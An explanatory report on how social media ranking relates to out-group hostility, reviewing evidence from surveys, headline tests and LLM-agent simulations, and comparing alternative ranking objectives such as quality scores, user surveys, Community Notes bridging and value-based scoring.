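Under Cunningham's formula for weighting scores, a company that pursues retention may do best to penalise hostile posts. Let b now stand for the correlation between a post's hostility and its effect on retention, and c for the correlation between hostility and predicted engagement. If a = 0.5 and c = 0.3, the best weight on hostility is negative whenever b is below 0.15. Hostile posts could then help retention slightly and still warrant a penalty, because engagement ranking overrates them. If b is above 0.15, the company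 should rank them higher than engagement alone would. In Cunningham's table of correlations, b is about zero, which favours a penalty, but he also reports that demoting sensitive content often hurts retention. His category also includes nudity and bad language, so neither finding is conclusive for out-group hostility.

Moehring and colleagues reject Mark Zuckerberg's description of the appeal of borderline content as a "natural pattern", because ranking rewards people for making such content. Iyer says that when he was at Meta, many publishers complained that its incentives led them to publish things they were not proud of. If so, a new ranking would change what people post as well as which posts others see. An experiment that alters the feeds of a small group of readers misses most of that effect, because publishers still write for all the readers whose feeds haven't changed.

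## The case that contempt comes from users and networks

People who hold the third position doubt that contempt would fall much even if ranking stopped rewarding publishers for contemptuous posts. In their view, some users attack opponents wherever they can find an audience, many more click on and share the attacks, and networks of followers spread them further. If they are right, a company could give up advertising or engagement ranking and most of the contempt would remain.

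Older media provide some support for the view that contempt comes from users and networks. Cable news and tabloids, which sell advertising but have no personalised ranking, share the incentive problem that Mark Zuckerberg described, and Myanmar's government-controlled media also carried hate speech. Contempt can therefore spread without a ranked feed, but we can't infer from these cases how much of it would remain on Facebook or X without the ranking.

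### Who is hostile

A popular explanation of online hostility is that human psychology suits face-to-face conversation, so ordinary people behave worse when they can't see whom they are talking to. Bor and Petersen (2021) tested this in *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, using eight studies with 8,434 participants in the United States and Denmark. In four surveys, they asked how often, both online and face to face, people did things such as making political comments that others could take as offensive or threatening.

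Bor and Petersen found that people who were hostile online also tended to be hostile in person, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.89, and that average hostility was not higher online in any of the four surveys. These results count against the popular explanation, which implies that many people who are calm in person are hostile online. The hostile people also tended to have a strong drive for status, and were more likely to agree, for example, that they would enjoy being famous and powerful even at a high risk of assassination. In Aarhus University's *The internet does not turn people into trolls*, Bor grants that fast written exchanges cause misunderstandings but calls personality "a much stronger driver of online hostility".

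Online discussions may feel worse because more people can see the hostile ones. On a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (several times a day), Danes rated how often they saw someone insult a stranger at about 0.17 face to face and 0.38 online. For insults aimed at themselves, the figures were 0.11 and 0.15. The gaps were smaller among Americans.

These surveys rely on what people admit. Someone who admits to threatening people online may also be more willing to admit doing it in person, which would inflate the correlation. And if the same hostile people reach far more onlookers online, as the finding about visibility suggests, ranking may be part of the reason.

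Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026), in *Social media users experience more political hostility*, extended the surveys to 15,202 people in 30 countries. People who were hostile online were also hostile offline in every country. But the amount of online hostility people encountered ranged from 0.18 in Sweden to 0.46 in Turkey on a similar scale, and was higher in less democratic and less economically equal countries. The largest platforms operate in many of these countries, so differences this large suggest that conditions outside the platforms matter. However, the data are observational, and companies may moderate some languages better than others.

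The researchers found no relationship between people's online hostility and their affective polarization. A feed that made readers feel warmer toward the other party might therefore do little to reduce hostile posts.

Evidence from actual posts suggests that hostile users have an audience. Rasmussen, Osmundsen and Petersen (2026), in *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users*, linked survey answers to 9.25 million posts from 2019 to 2021. The more hostile users were more interested in politics, knew more about it, posted more often and had more followers. But they gathered many of those followers on a service that already ranked most people's feeds, so the ranking could partly explain their popularity.

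### What readers click

The best evidence that readers reward contempt comes from Upworthy, a website that tested several headlines for the same story on its visitors. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) analysed 43,932 of these headlines, which visitors had seen about 164 million times. Upworthy showed visitors headlines at random and kept the story the same, so a difference in clicks can be attributed to the headline.

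Negative language alone in a headline raised the click rate by 4.3%, and language about group identity alone raised it by 5.9%. Together they raised it by 9.9%, close to the sum of the two effects. The target made a larger difference. Negativity about an out-group raised the click rate by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negativity about the reader's own group.

These are relative changes. If a plain headline got 100 clicks from 10,000 showings (an invented figure), an attack on an out-group would get about 114. An editor who refused to run the attack would lose roughly one click in eight on that story. That gives editors a real incentive to run attacks even without a ranking algorithm, but the loss is far too small to force a choice between contempt and bankruptcy. Some readers who clicked on the attack may also have regretted it.

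Upworthy's tests are also old. Digital Content Next's *Do negative headlines drive news traffic* (2023), which covers an earlier analysis of them, dates the data to 2013–2015 and raises the question of whether the results would still hold. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* gives some reason to doubt that they would. Across headline tests on 398 news platforms, negative wording had no average effect on engagement, but the effect varied widely between platforms. In further experiments, negative language put off readers who wanted credible information but could attract readers who wanted enjoyment. The paper covers negativity in general rather than attacks on out-groups, so it does not contradict the 14.1% figure, but it suggests that demand depends on which readers a service attracts.

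Sharing seems to follow a similar pattern. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why social media users like sharing negative news*, Joe Watson reports that users share negative articles about the other political side more readily than those about their own. His colleague David Stillwell suspects that ranking partly explains why Facebook and Twitter users share different amounts of negative news.

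### A social network without people

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built an artificial network of 500 users to find out what a social network would look like if nobody had ever ranked it by engagement. Surveys and headline tests can't show this. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays each user based on a profile. Each profile combines an age, income, religion and party from a large survey of American voters with a job and hobbies that a language model made up.

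The simulation runs for 10,000 steps. At each step the program picks a random user, who may write a post about one of ten news headlines, repost something from a timeline of ten posts, or follow someone. The language model makes these decisions based on the user's biography and the relevant posts or headlines. Five posts in the timeline come from accounts the user follows. The other five come from strangers, and the program favours posts that many users have reposted.

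Three familiar problems appeared:

- Users separated by party. The average score on an index of cross-party ties was −0.84, which means that about 92% of ties were within a party and 8% across.
- A few users got most of the attention. The top 10% had 75–80% of all followers, and 10% of posts got 90% of the reposts.
- Stronger partisans had slightly more followers. The correlation was 0.11, so strength of partisanship accounts for only about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

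Larooij and Törnberg think reposting causes much of this. A repost shows a post to the reposter's followers, some of whom then follow its author and see more from that person. If people repost mainly what stirs their partisan feelings, those feelings determine who becomes visible.

The researchers conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimisation. But their basic network includes a simple version of both, since popularity helps decide half of every timeline. One of their six interventions is a better test because it showed strangers' posts newest first.

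| Intervention | What users saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first | Strangers' posts in order of time | The most-followed user had 56 followers instead of 203; separation by party did not fall; strong partisans gained influence |
| Less popular posts | More posts with few reposts | The most-followed user had 132 followers; no measurable effect on the other two problems |
| Opposing views | More posts from the other party's supporters | Little change |
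| "Bridging attributes" | More posts that a classifier rated high on empathy and reasoning | Cross-party ties rose from 8% to 13%; strong partisans lost much of their advantage; attention became more concentrated |
| No popularity counts | No follower or repost numbers | Users followed and reposted more; little change in the three problems |
| No biographies | No biography when deciding whom to follow | Little change |

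Removing popularity from the selection thus greatly reduced the concentration of attention but did nothing about separation by party. This supports the view that users sort themselves, at least in the simulation. The classifier did best on partisanship, although its gain in cross-party ties was small enough that one of the five runs of the unaltered network reached the same level. (Bridging usually means favouring posts that people who disagree with each other both approve of. The classifier looked only at the language of a post.)

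Larooij and Törnberg treat these results as upper bounds, because their interventions were more extreme than a real company would accept. But the four interventions that changed which posts appeared affected only the five posts from strangers. A ranking that also reordered posts from followed accounts might have a larger effect.

The main limitation on the question of contempt is that the researchers measured who followed and reposted whom, not whether the posts were hostile. A network can split by party even when its members write politely. The simulation also has no advertisements, and its users never leave out of annoyance, so it cannot show what any of the changes would cost a company. Larooij and Törnberg say the simulation leaves open whether such designs can coexist with high engagement and satisfied users.

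### How far to trust the simulation

A language model is also an odd stand-in for a person who has never used a ranked feed, because it has probably learned how people behave on social media partly from posts on services that rank by engagement. It may therefore reproduce habits that ranking encouraged.

Small choices in a simulation's setup can also change its results. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play a game in which each could cooperate or defect. Presenting the same personality as a bullet list instead of a paragraph cut cooperation by 76 percentage points with one language model and hardly changed it with another. In their echo-chamber simulation, showing agents ten posts instead of five raised the share of interactions between like-minded agents from 54% to 57%. They did not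 test the Amsterdam network, but they argue that simulations used to judge interventions need the most thorough checks. Larooij and Törnberg reran their base analyses with two other language models and got the same broad patterns, which answers part of the criticism.

Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, reject the assumption that giving agents roles and a network is enough to produce realistic group behaviour. Larooij and Törnberg concede the underlying difficulty in the title of their review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*. *Position* is more favourable and considers such simulations good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, which fairly describes what the Amsterdam network can support.

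*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a simulation in which 13,835 LLM agents read real posts from X. Adding verified news to the feed had an effect in the same direction as in a comparable study of humans. The order of posts also mattered, since moving news to the top of the feed increased engagement with it more than adding news did.

Törnberg has since made the argument about sorting without language models. Törnberg (2026), in *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity*, puts 2,000 agents with one of two opinions into 20 communities. Each agent meets ten random members of its community and moves to another one, picked at random, if too few of them agree with it. Suppose an agent is very tolerant and leaves only if at most one of the ten agrees. In an evenly mixed community the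 chance of that is

(1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 1.1%

About 21 agents therefore leave in the first round. This leaves some of the others more outnumbered, so more agents leave, and within 50 rounds the communities are almost completely sorted. Personalised feeds can slow this down under some conditions, because agents who see more agreement have less reason to leave. The result weakens the idea that removing personalisation must bring opposing sides together. But it only covers where people with different opinions end up, not how they talk about each other.

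### Whether a feed has to meet the demand

Even if many users want hostile posts, a company may not have to supply them. X's software picks a few dozen posts from well over a thousand candidates, and a reader who would click on a sneer at the other party might also click on a photo of a newborn. The headline tests show that hostility attracts readers, but they don't rule out that other material would too.

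Although Marie co-authored the 30-country study, he accepts much of this objection in *Algorithms and outrage* (2024). He traces hostility to personality and social conditions, but adds that algorithms tend to promote hostile posts even where such posts are a small share of what people write. Moderate users often stay out of political arguments, so readers come to think hostile views are more common than they are.

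Experiments also show that ranking affects polarization. Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* reports that researchers reduced the polarizing effect of X feeds by reordering them. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* reports that participants formed more polarized and less accurate beliefs with an engagement-based ranking than with an alternative. Both results concern what readers feel or believe, so they don't settle how much hostility users would seek out for themselves.

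Defenders of the demand-side view can reply that a company controls only part of what its users see. People choose whom to follow, and they can search for hostile posts or move to a service that offers more of them. An experiment that gave users in India random feeds helps show how far people will go to find such posts, and services without advertising show whether demand for them depends on advertising.

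Even if this reply is right, contempt can be avoided. If users want it badly, a company that shows less of it will lose some of their time, and the dispute is then over how much. Ranking may also affect the supply of hostile posts more than the surveys suggest. Bor and Petersen studied individuals, who seem to be about as hostile offline as online. Publishers that attack out-groups to get clicks may stop if the attacks no longer get them.

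## Ranking objectives proposed in place of engagement

Publishers adapt to whatever a ranking rewards, so anyone who wants to drop engagement has to say what a feed should reward instead. The proposals measure different things, but most of them follow the same steps. A company collects judgments on a small number of posts, trains a model to predict the same judgment for all the others, and adds the prediction to the value function with its own weight:

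score = engagement terms + w × predicted judgment

In an invented example, a feed ranks two posts about a school levy, a local tax that pays for schools. One reads, "That party voted down the levy because it likes its voters ignorant." The other explains what the levy would cost each household. A reader who supports the levy has a 10% chance of liking the attack, a 4% chance of reposting it and a 3% chance of replying. The chances for the explainer are 12%, 2% and 1%. With X's weights of August 2026 (0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 5 for a reply), the attack scores 0.24 and the explainer 0.13. Engagement ranking puts the attack first, mainly because the reader is more likely to reply to it.

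### Quality scores

A quality score rates a post or its source and is the same for every viewer. Cunningham and colleagues describe three ways to produce one: paid raters read posts, a classifier learns from the raters' labels, or engineers write a fixed rule. LinkedIn, for example, predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". Facebook has scored websites by their position in the network of links between sites.

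Quality scores work as soon as a post appears, because a classifier needs only the post's text and a source score needs only its origin. Source scores can also catch problems that the text does not reveal. In 2019 a Facebook analysis found that people in Kosovo and Macedonia ran many of the most popular American pages for groups such as Christians and African Americans. Their main tactic was to repost copied material that had already done well. A classifier that looks only at text would score a copied post the same as the original.

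A quality score's main weakness is that it measures only what its designers defined. The attack on the levy's opponents is politely worded, so classifiers for abuse and for sensational headlines might both fail to flag it.

Companies also find it hard to learn how much engagement they lose by ranking for quality. If a feed ranks posts by both quality and predicted engagement, a low-quality post gets in only when its predicted engagement is high. Low quality and high engagement will then go together among the posts users see, even if they are unrelated among all the candidates. Cunningham and colleagues therefore warn against estimating the correlation from the posts users see, although many of the platform staff at their workshop believed that the conflict between quality and engagement was real and large.

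### Item-level surveys

An item-level survey asks a user about one post, for instance whether it was worth their time. The company picks users at random, so the answers do not come mostly from the small minority who do most of the clicking and commenting. It can ask about only a tiny share of posts, so a model has to predict the remaining answers from the post, the user and the user's past behaviour. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys.

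One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' actual answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation. If predictions and answers are jointly normal, the model would pick the better-rated of two random posts about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A weak model is more useful when a feed chooses a few posts from a large pool. Under the same assumption, the 2% of posts with the highest predictions would get actual answers about half a standard deviation above average, though many individual predictions would still be wrong.

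Suppose the model predicts a 35% chance that the reader will say the attack was worth their time and a 55% chance for the explainer. The explainer then ranks first once the survey's weight exceeds 0.55. However, a model with little information makes predictions that are closer together. If it predicted 43% and 47%, the weight would have to exceed 2.75. A company can therefore add a survey to its value function and see almost no change in the feed.

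Meta uses a survey model to rank Reels, Facebook's short videos. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), the company asks randomly chosen users to answer "How well does this video match your interests?" on a five-point scale. Lakhani (2026), in *Meta's New Reels Algorithm Prioritises "True Interest" Over Engagement*, reports that the model raised precision in identifying what users want to see from 48.3% to 63.2%. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) says the feed now includes more niche videos. But a video that mocks the other party may match a partisan's interests very well.

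Small changes in a survey question can change the answers a great deal. Workshop participants often got different results depending on whether they asked if a post angered the user or if it would anger other people. They also found that users rarely give anything below 4 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is too low a standard to separate good posts from excellent ones, so YouTube has tried a scale with one negative option and four positive ones, ending in "absolutely outstanding". The same model may also predict answers well for posts about cats but badly for posts about politics, where the company most needs accurate predictions.

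### Stated preference and user controls

Ranking by stated preference means showing people what they say they want to see. A company can ask users whether they want more posts like the one shown, as Facebook began to do in 2022, or it can use their settings and the accounts they follow. The Knight-Georgetown Institute considers users' settings the most robust evidence and accepts survey-based predictions when settings are missing.

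Asking people what they want can produce a different feed from watching what they do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment by Smitha Milli and co-authors in which Twitter users were somewhat less keen to see more of the political posts in their timelines than more of the others. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes a project in which researchers and Meta employees altered Facebook's ranking for volunteers so that it would respond to their feedback over several months.

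Even if a feed ranks posts by what users say they want, some users will ask for contempt. A keen supporter of a levy, for example, might say they would rather see an attack on its opponents than an explainer about it. Others may give the answer they think reflects well on them and then ignore the posts they asked for. When users' answers and behaviour differ, the company has to decide which is the better guide, and more data of either kind will not settle that.

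User controls include muting a word, blocking an account and tapping "not interested". Muting a word needs no prediction, since the software can remove any post that contains it. Other controls supply training data. X's ranking model learns from taps on "not interested", so a few people's taps also affect the feeds of people who never use the button. Facebook announced a similar button for Reels in October 2025, according to Tubefilter's *Meta's TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025).

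Most platforms at the workshop said that no more than a few percent of users adjust what they see in any way other than following accounts. Changing a default has far more effect than offering a setting. When Meta let people hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but 35% left the counts hidden when that was the default.

Even rare feedback can be useful. On Facebook in 2022, people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when the company added a model of light negative feedback, such as tapping the X in the corner of a post, the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%, and the share of posts that users called worth their time rose.

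Some users abuse these tools by reporting or blocking posts to bury an opponent's views, and some organise others to join in. Platforms respond by capping the influence of any one user's reports, or by giving more weight to people whose past reports have proved reliable.

### Inferring value from return visits

Another approach is to treat a return visit as evidence that earlier visits were worthwhile, without asking users anything. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) has a model that helps explain why counting clicks is not enough. In the model, a popular item has the same value to every user, while the value of a niche item varies. Suppose the popular item is always worth 2 points, and the niche item is worth 10 points to 30% of users and nothing to the rest, who skip it. Recommending the popular item gets a click every time and yields 2 points. Recommending the niche item gets a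 click 30% of the time and yields 3 points on average. A company that counts clicks will choose the popular item.

If people return more often after worthwhile visits, the company can use how often they return to estimate how much value they get. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models a user whose rate of engagement rises when the value of what they see exceeds a certain level and falls otherwise. If the value stays too low, the rate drops to zero and the user leaves. Interest also declines during long use, so a well-timed break can increase use later.

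*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) separates impulse from value by how long each affects a person's visits, with the effect of impulse fading sooner. Suppose a quarrel raises a user's chance of opening the app by 4 percentage points the next day, and this effect halves every day. A useful post raises the chance by only 1 point, but its effect takes two weeks to halve. After seven days the quarrel has produced 0.079 extra visits and the useful post 0.061. In the long run the totals are 0.08 and 0.21. A one-week test would therefore favor the quarrel, even though the useful post eventually produces more visits.

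Real visits mix many posts, so the two effects are much harder to separate. The method also relies on the assumption that lasting effects reflect value. A person may return for months out of habit or because of a long-running feud, and return data alone cannot distinguish them from a satisfied user. The data also do not record harm to the people the posts attack.

### Bridging and Community Notes

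Bridging favours an item when people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. The largest working example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to the public only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* describes the system of the same name that Meta has introduced on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

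Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the method under the programme's original name. It predicts each rating as

r̂ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- r̂ is the predicted rating that user u gives note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. A rating of "somewhat helpful" counts as 0.5 in later versions.
- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the leniency of this particular user.
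- fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the user and the note on a line of viewpoints. If both are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and raises the prediction. If they are on opposite sides, it lowers the prediction.
- iₙ is the note's intercept, the helpfulness that remains after the other terms have explained what they can. It serves as the note's score.

Nobody tells the software who is on the left or the right. It learns all these numbers from the ratings, by making the following sum as small as possible:

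Σ(r − r̂)² + 0.15 × (iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The first part measures prediction errors, and the rest penalises large values. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so when either could explain a note's popularity, the software attributes most of it to viewpoint. In the 2022 version, a note needed an intercept of at least 0.40 to be shown publicly, and one at or below −0.08 counted as not helpful.

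Suppose 20 people rate two notes. Sixteen are at −1 on the line and four are at +1. To keep the sums short, fix μ at 0.3 and assume nobody is unusually lenient.

| | Note liked by one side | Note liked by both |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the 16 | 16 | 12 |
| Helpful ratings from the 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Share of all ratings | 80% | 75% |
| Note's viewpoint, fₙ | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| Note's intercept, iₙ | 0.20 | 0.44 |
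| Shown to the public | No | Yes |

A simple vote would favour the note liked by one side. The factorisation in effect averages the two sides' approval rates, regardless of each side's size, and subtracts μ. The one-sided note averages 50% (100% and 0%), which leaves 0.20. The other note averages 75%, which leaves 0.45 before the penalties reduce it slightly.

The unequal penalties matter most when one side has not rated the note. If ten people at −1 rate a note helpful and nobody else rates it, its intercept is 0.12, compared with about 0.35 under equal penalties.

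Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, compared this method with an earlier rule that required 84% of ratings to be helpful. In a survey experiment in December 2021, notes chosen by factorisation made people 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet, compared with 22% for notes chosen under the earlier rule. When they tested the final version in April 2022, the reduction was 26%.

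### How bridging fails

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found that X had published 10.85% of the notes overall, 27.2% of those about scams and 6.7% of those about immigration. Words such as "giveaway" and "ethereum" were typical of published notes near the political centre. Bridging thus works best on topics where partisans already had little to disagree about.

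People may also disagree along more than one line. The Twitter team used a single line because a second added little in their small dataset. With far more ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos found that a second line reduced prediction error by 6%. They interpret it as trust in institutions, which divides people especially over Covid and Ukraine. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement along the second line and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding the second line to the model would not by itself get the divisive notes published, since their intercepts are low with or without it. X would have to decide whether a note must bridge both divisions or only one.

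In small communities, the more basic problem is a shortage of raters. The median note in Greek received 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.76% of Greek notes. Adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate was 11.68%, close to the overall figure. The lower Greek rate was therefore due to too few people rating the notes, not to a bias against Greek in the formula.

Organised groups can also try to sway the result. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a note that lost its "helpful" status after the person whose post it corrected asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate it down. The timing suggests that the campaign worked, though other raters may have changed the result. Andreou and Sirivianos cite simulations in which small coordinated groups could influence which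 notes appeared.

A feed has to rank a new post before either side has reacted to it, whereas a note can wait for ratings. The company would therefore need to predict each side's approval, and could use the lower prediction as the bridging score. Suppose that 70% of the levy's supporters and 5% of its opponents would approve of the attack, and that 50% of supporters and 40% of opponents would approve of the explainer. If the predictions were accurate, the attack would score 5% and the explainer 40%.

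| Score | Attack | Explainer | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.24 | 0.13 | Attack |
| Survey, for the original reader | 0.35 | 0.55 | Explainer |
| Survey, for a keener supporter | 0.60 | 0.50 | Attack |
| Bridging | 0.05 | 0.40 | Explainer |

The survey moves the explainer up only for readers who would rate it higher, whereas bridging moves it up for everyone, because the score depends partly on how the people under attack respond. This makes bridging the proposal aimed most directly at out-group hostility. But it protects only groups that the formula counts as a side. A post sneering at a small religious minority could score well if supporters of both parties enjoyed it.

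### What different rankings did to beliefs

*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026), which Jason Burton and two co-authors presented at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, tested bridging against other rules. About 500 Americans first voted on 72 short posts covering six topics. Another 1,000 or so then gave their opinion on each topic from 0 to 100, read three posts about it and gave their opinion again. The researchers chose the three posts in one of five ways:

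- at random;
- by the total number of votes, up or down;
- by upvotes from the reader's own political side, which they call personalised engagement ranking;
- by how evenly a post's upvotes were split between liberals and conservatives, which was the bridging rule;
- by upvotes from the other side plus "pass" votes from the reader's own side, a rule they call intelligence-based because it aims to show readers arguments that their own side neglects.

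Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The researchers measured whether opinions on these topics moved closer together. The other three were forecasts, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record, so the researchers could check whether beliefs became more accurate.

In an earlier version with the same title, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) repeatedly drew groups of 100 people from each condition and compared them. Groups with the bridging feed moved closer together than groups with the personalised feed in 65% of comparisons, but they moved closer together than groups with random posts in only 35%, and than groups with the most-voted posts in 38%. The intelligence-based feed produced more accurate average group forecasts than the personalised, random and bridging feeds, but usually less accurate ones than the feed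 of most-voted posts.

The personalised feed did worst on both agreement and accuracy, even though readers gave its posts the most upvotes and rated them the most insightful. The experiment is therefore better evidence against showing people what their own side approves of than for bridging.

The bridging rule may have been part of the problem. It rewarded an even split of approval rather than the amount, so a post with ten upvotes from each side would outrank one with 90 from one side and 80 from the other. Community Notes would not rank them that way. Each condition had only about 200 people, so the repeated groups overlapped heavily and the percentages are weak evidence of how another sample would react.

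*Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that the effects varied greatly between topics. Co-author Philipp Lorenz-Spreen says there that a better algorithm has little value if people leave the platform. The experiment could not test whether they would leave, because the researchers paid participants to read the posts and gave them no rival feed.

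### Language models that score posts for values

A language model can score every post for qualities that once required human raters. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025; presented at CHI in 2026) uses 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, including caring, tolerance, tradition, achievement and dominance.

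GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value, using the text, images and links. A user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the feed ranks posts by

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

where v is a post's score on a value and w is the user's weight for it. If a user sets caring at 1 and achievement at −0.5, a post with 4 for caring and 2 for achievement gets 4 − 1 = 3. The system does not use engagement predictions, but it only reorders posts that X had already chosen for the user.

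The researchers checked the scores against human labels for 4,562 posts, each labelled by at least four people. GPT-4o differed from the average human label by 0.95 points, and an individual human differed from the other humans' average by 1.07. The model is therefore about as reliable as one person, but an error of nearly a point on a seven-point scale can easily reorder similar posts.

In one experiment, 141 people compared X's ranking of their own feed with a ranking based on a value they held strongly. They identified the value-based feed in 76% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. Recognition was about 90% for caring but no better than chance for "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting others. Another 250 people used sliders to set how much weight the ranking gave to different values. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, compared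 with 62% for those who changed several. The new order had almost no correlation with X's.

These results show that people can notice the effect of their choices, but not that they would prefer such a feed after a month, because each person took part in a single session on a research website. The five rankers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, by contrast, changed feeds that people were using in daily life.

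The scoring scale also limits what this system could do about contempt. A post gets 0 for tolerance whether it contradicts tolerance or has nothing to do with it, so the attack and the explainer could both get 0. If a user raised only the tolerance slider, the two posts would tie, and the system would keep X's original order with the attack first. The user could instead lower dominance, but that might also push down a boxer's boast about winning a title. A classifier built to detect attacks on out-groups would be more direct, but somebody would have to decide what counts as an attack.

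### Whether a platform may choose the values

Many people object that a private company has no standing to decide which values a billion users should see more of, whereas engagement ranking at least relies on the users' own clicks. A company that favours tolerance today could later favour obedience, either by its own choice or at a government's request.

A common response is that engagement ranking already favours some values. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured the feeds that X produced and found that values with a personal focus, such as pleasure and novelty, appeared more than twice as strongly as values with a social focus. Part of this difference may come from what people post and whom they follow. Still, a company that gives a reply ten times the weight of a like has made a choice that its users did not make. This shows that engagement ranking is not neutral, but it does not show that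 the company is entitled to choose a different objective.

Sliders could let each user choose, which would avoid much of the problem, but most people never change their settings, so the company's default decides what they see. Users who do change them might shut out every view they dislike. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can move a value from the normal range among other users, but someone would again have to set that limit.

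*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) argues that bridging gives discretion to users as a group rather than the platform, and points out that anyone can reproduce the decisions of Community Notes from public code and data. That reproducibility is a strong reply to the charge of secret bias. But X still chose the threshold of 0.40 and chose to place viewpoints on a single line, and a small minority of raters casts most of the ratings.

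The content of a feed also depends on whose votes are used to select posts. *Cura* (2023) describes a system that selects posts according to the votes of chosen users, called curators. Given the same posts from Reddit's politics forum, curators with different perspectives produced feeds with very different content.

Surveys can give a company some legitimacy, because it can say that users rated certain posts low-quality. However, Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. Former employees have claimed that Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. An outsider could check whether a company had picked its question this way only if it published the questions it had rejected.

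The Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests that small groups of users could study the options in depth and that platforms could apply their conclusions to everyone. Such a panel would have a better claim to speak for users than engineers do. But it would not represent people who never open the app, who can also be harmed by what it spreads. The University of Copenhagen reports that Burton and his colleagues think regulation may be necessary because companies may reject any ranking that threatens their business.

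## Whether hostility earns more engagement and whether ranking adds to it

Pushing hostile posts down the feed threatens a company's business only if those posts hold attention well. The belief that attacks on opponents hold attention rests largely on counts of likes and shares. A separate question is whether engagement ranking shows people more of these attacks than they would otherwise see from the accounts they follow. Researchers have studied this by comparing ranked feeds with newest-first ones.

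### Posts about the other party

The claim that hostility earns more engagement comes mainly from *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, by Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021). They analysed 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress, most of them from 2016 to 2020. In each post they counted the names of politicians and about ten labels for each political side, such as "leftist" or "right-wing". In a Fox News post, a Democrat's name counted as an out-group word and a Republican's name as an in-group word.

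Rathje and colleagues found that each out-group word was associated with a 67% increase in the odds of a share, after adjusting for factors such as an account's follower count and whether the post had a link. The increase was 41% for news outlets and 99% for members of Congress. Each negative-emotion word was associated with a 14% increase, and in-group words had no clear effect.

Despite the paper's title, this method counts mentions of opponents, not hostility toward them. One of the most shared posts from liberal outlets reported that President Trump had been impeached, without attacking anyone. A sneer at "people who vote for that party" would probably not be counted, because it names no one on the lists. Readers' reactions are better evidence of hostility, though a reader can be angry about an event without feeling contempt for a group. On Facebook, each out-group word roughly doubled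 the number of "angry" reactions and had no clear effect on "love" reactions.

Rathje and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational. People share news of an impeachment because it matters, and an outlet can hardly report one without naming the president. So some of the 67% may reflect the importance of the news.

The figures also leave out how many people saw each post. Suppose an account's usual post reaches 2,000 people and gets 10 shares per 1,000 of them. An attack could get 67% more shares in two quite different ways (the figures are invented):

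| | People who see it | Shares per 1,000 people | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual post | 2,000 | 10 | 20 |
| Attack that readers are keener to share | 2,000 | 16.7 | 33 |
| Attack that the software shows to more people | 3,340 | 10 | 33 |

A researcher who knows only the follower and share counts cannot tell whether readers or the software produced the extra 13 shares. The two probably reinforce each other, since software that predicts more shares for a post will show it to more people.

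The Upworthy tests avoid this problem because visitors saw headlines at random. In those tests, negativity about an out-group raised clicks by 14.1%. Clicking on a headline is different from sharing a post, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But the tests suggest that readers do prefer attacks, though perhaps much less strongly than share counts imply.

Rathje and colleagues also couldn't tell who was sharing the posts. This matters to a company that sells advertising, because a small group of committed partisans can produce many shares. An attack that delights 2% of the people who see it and bores or annoys the rest may be shared often and still shorten the average visit.

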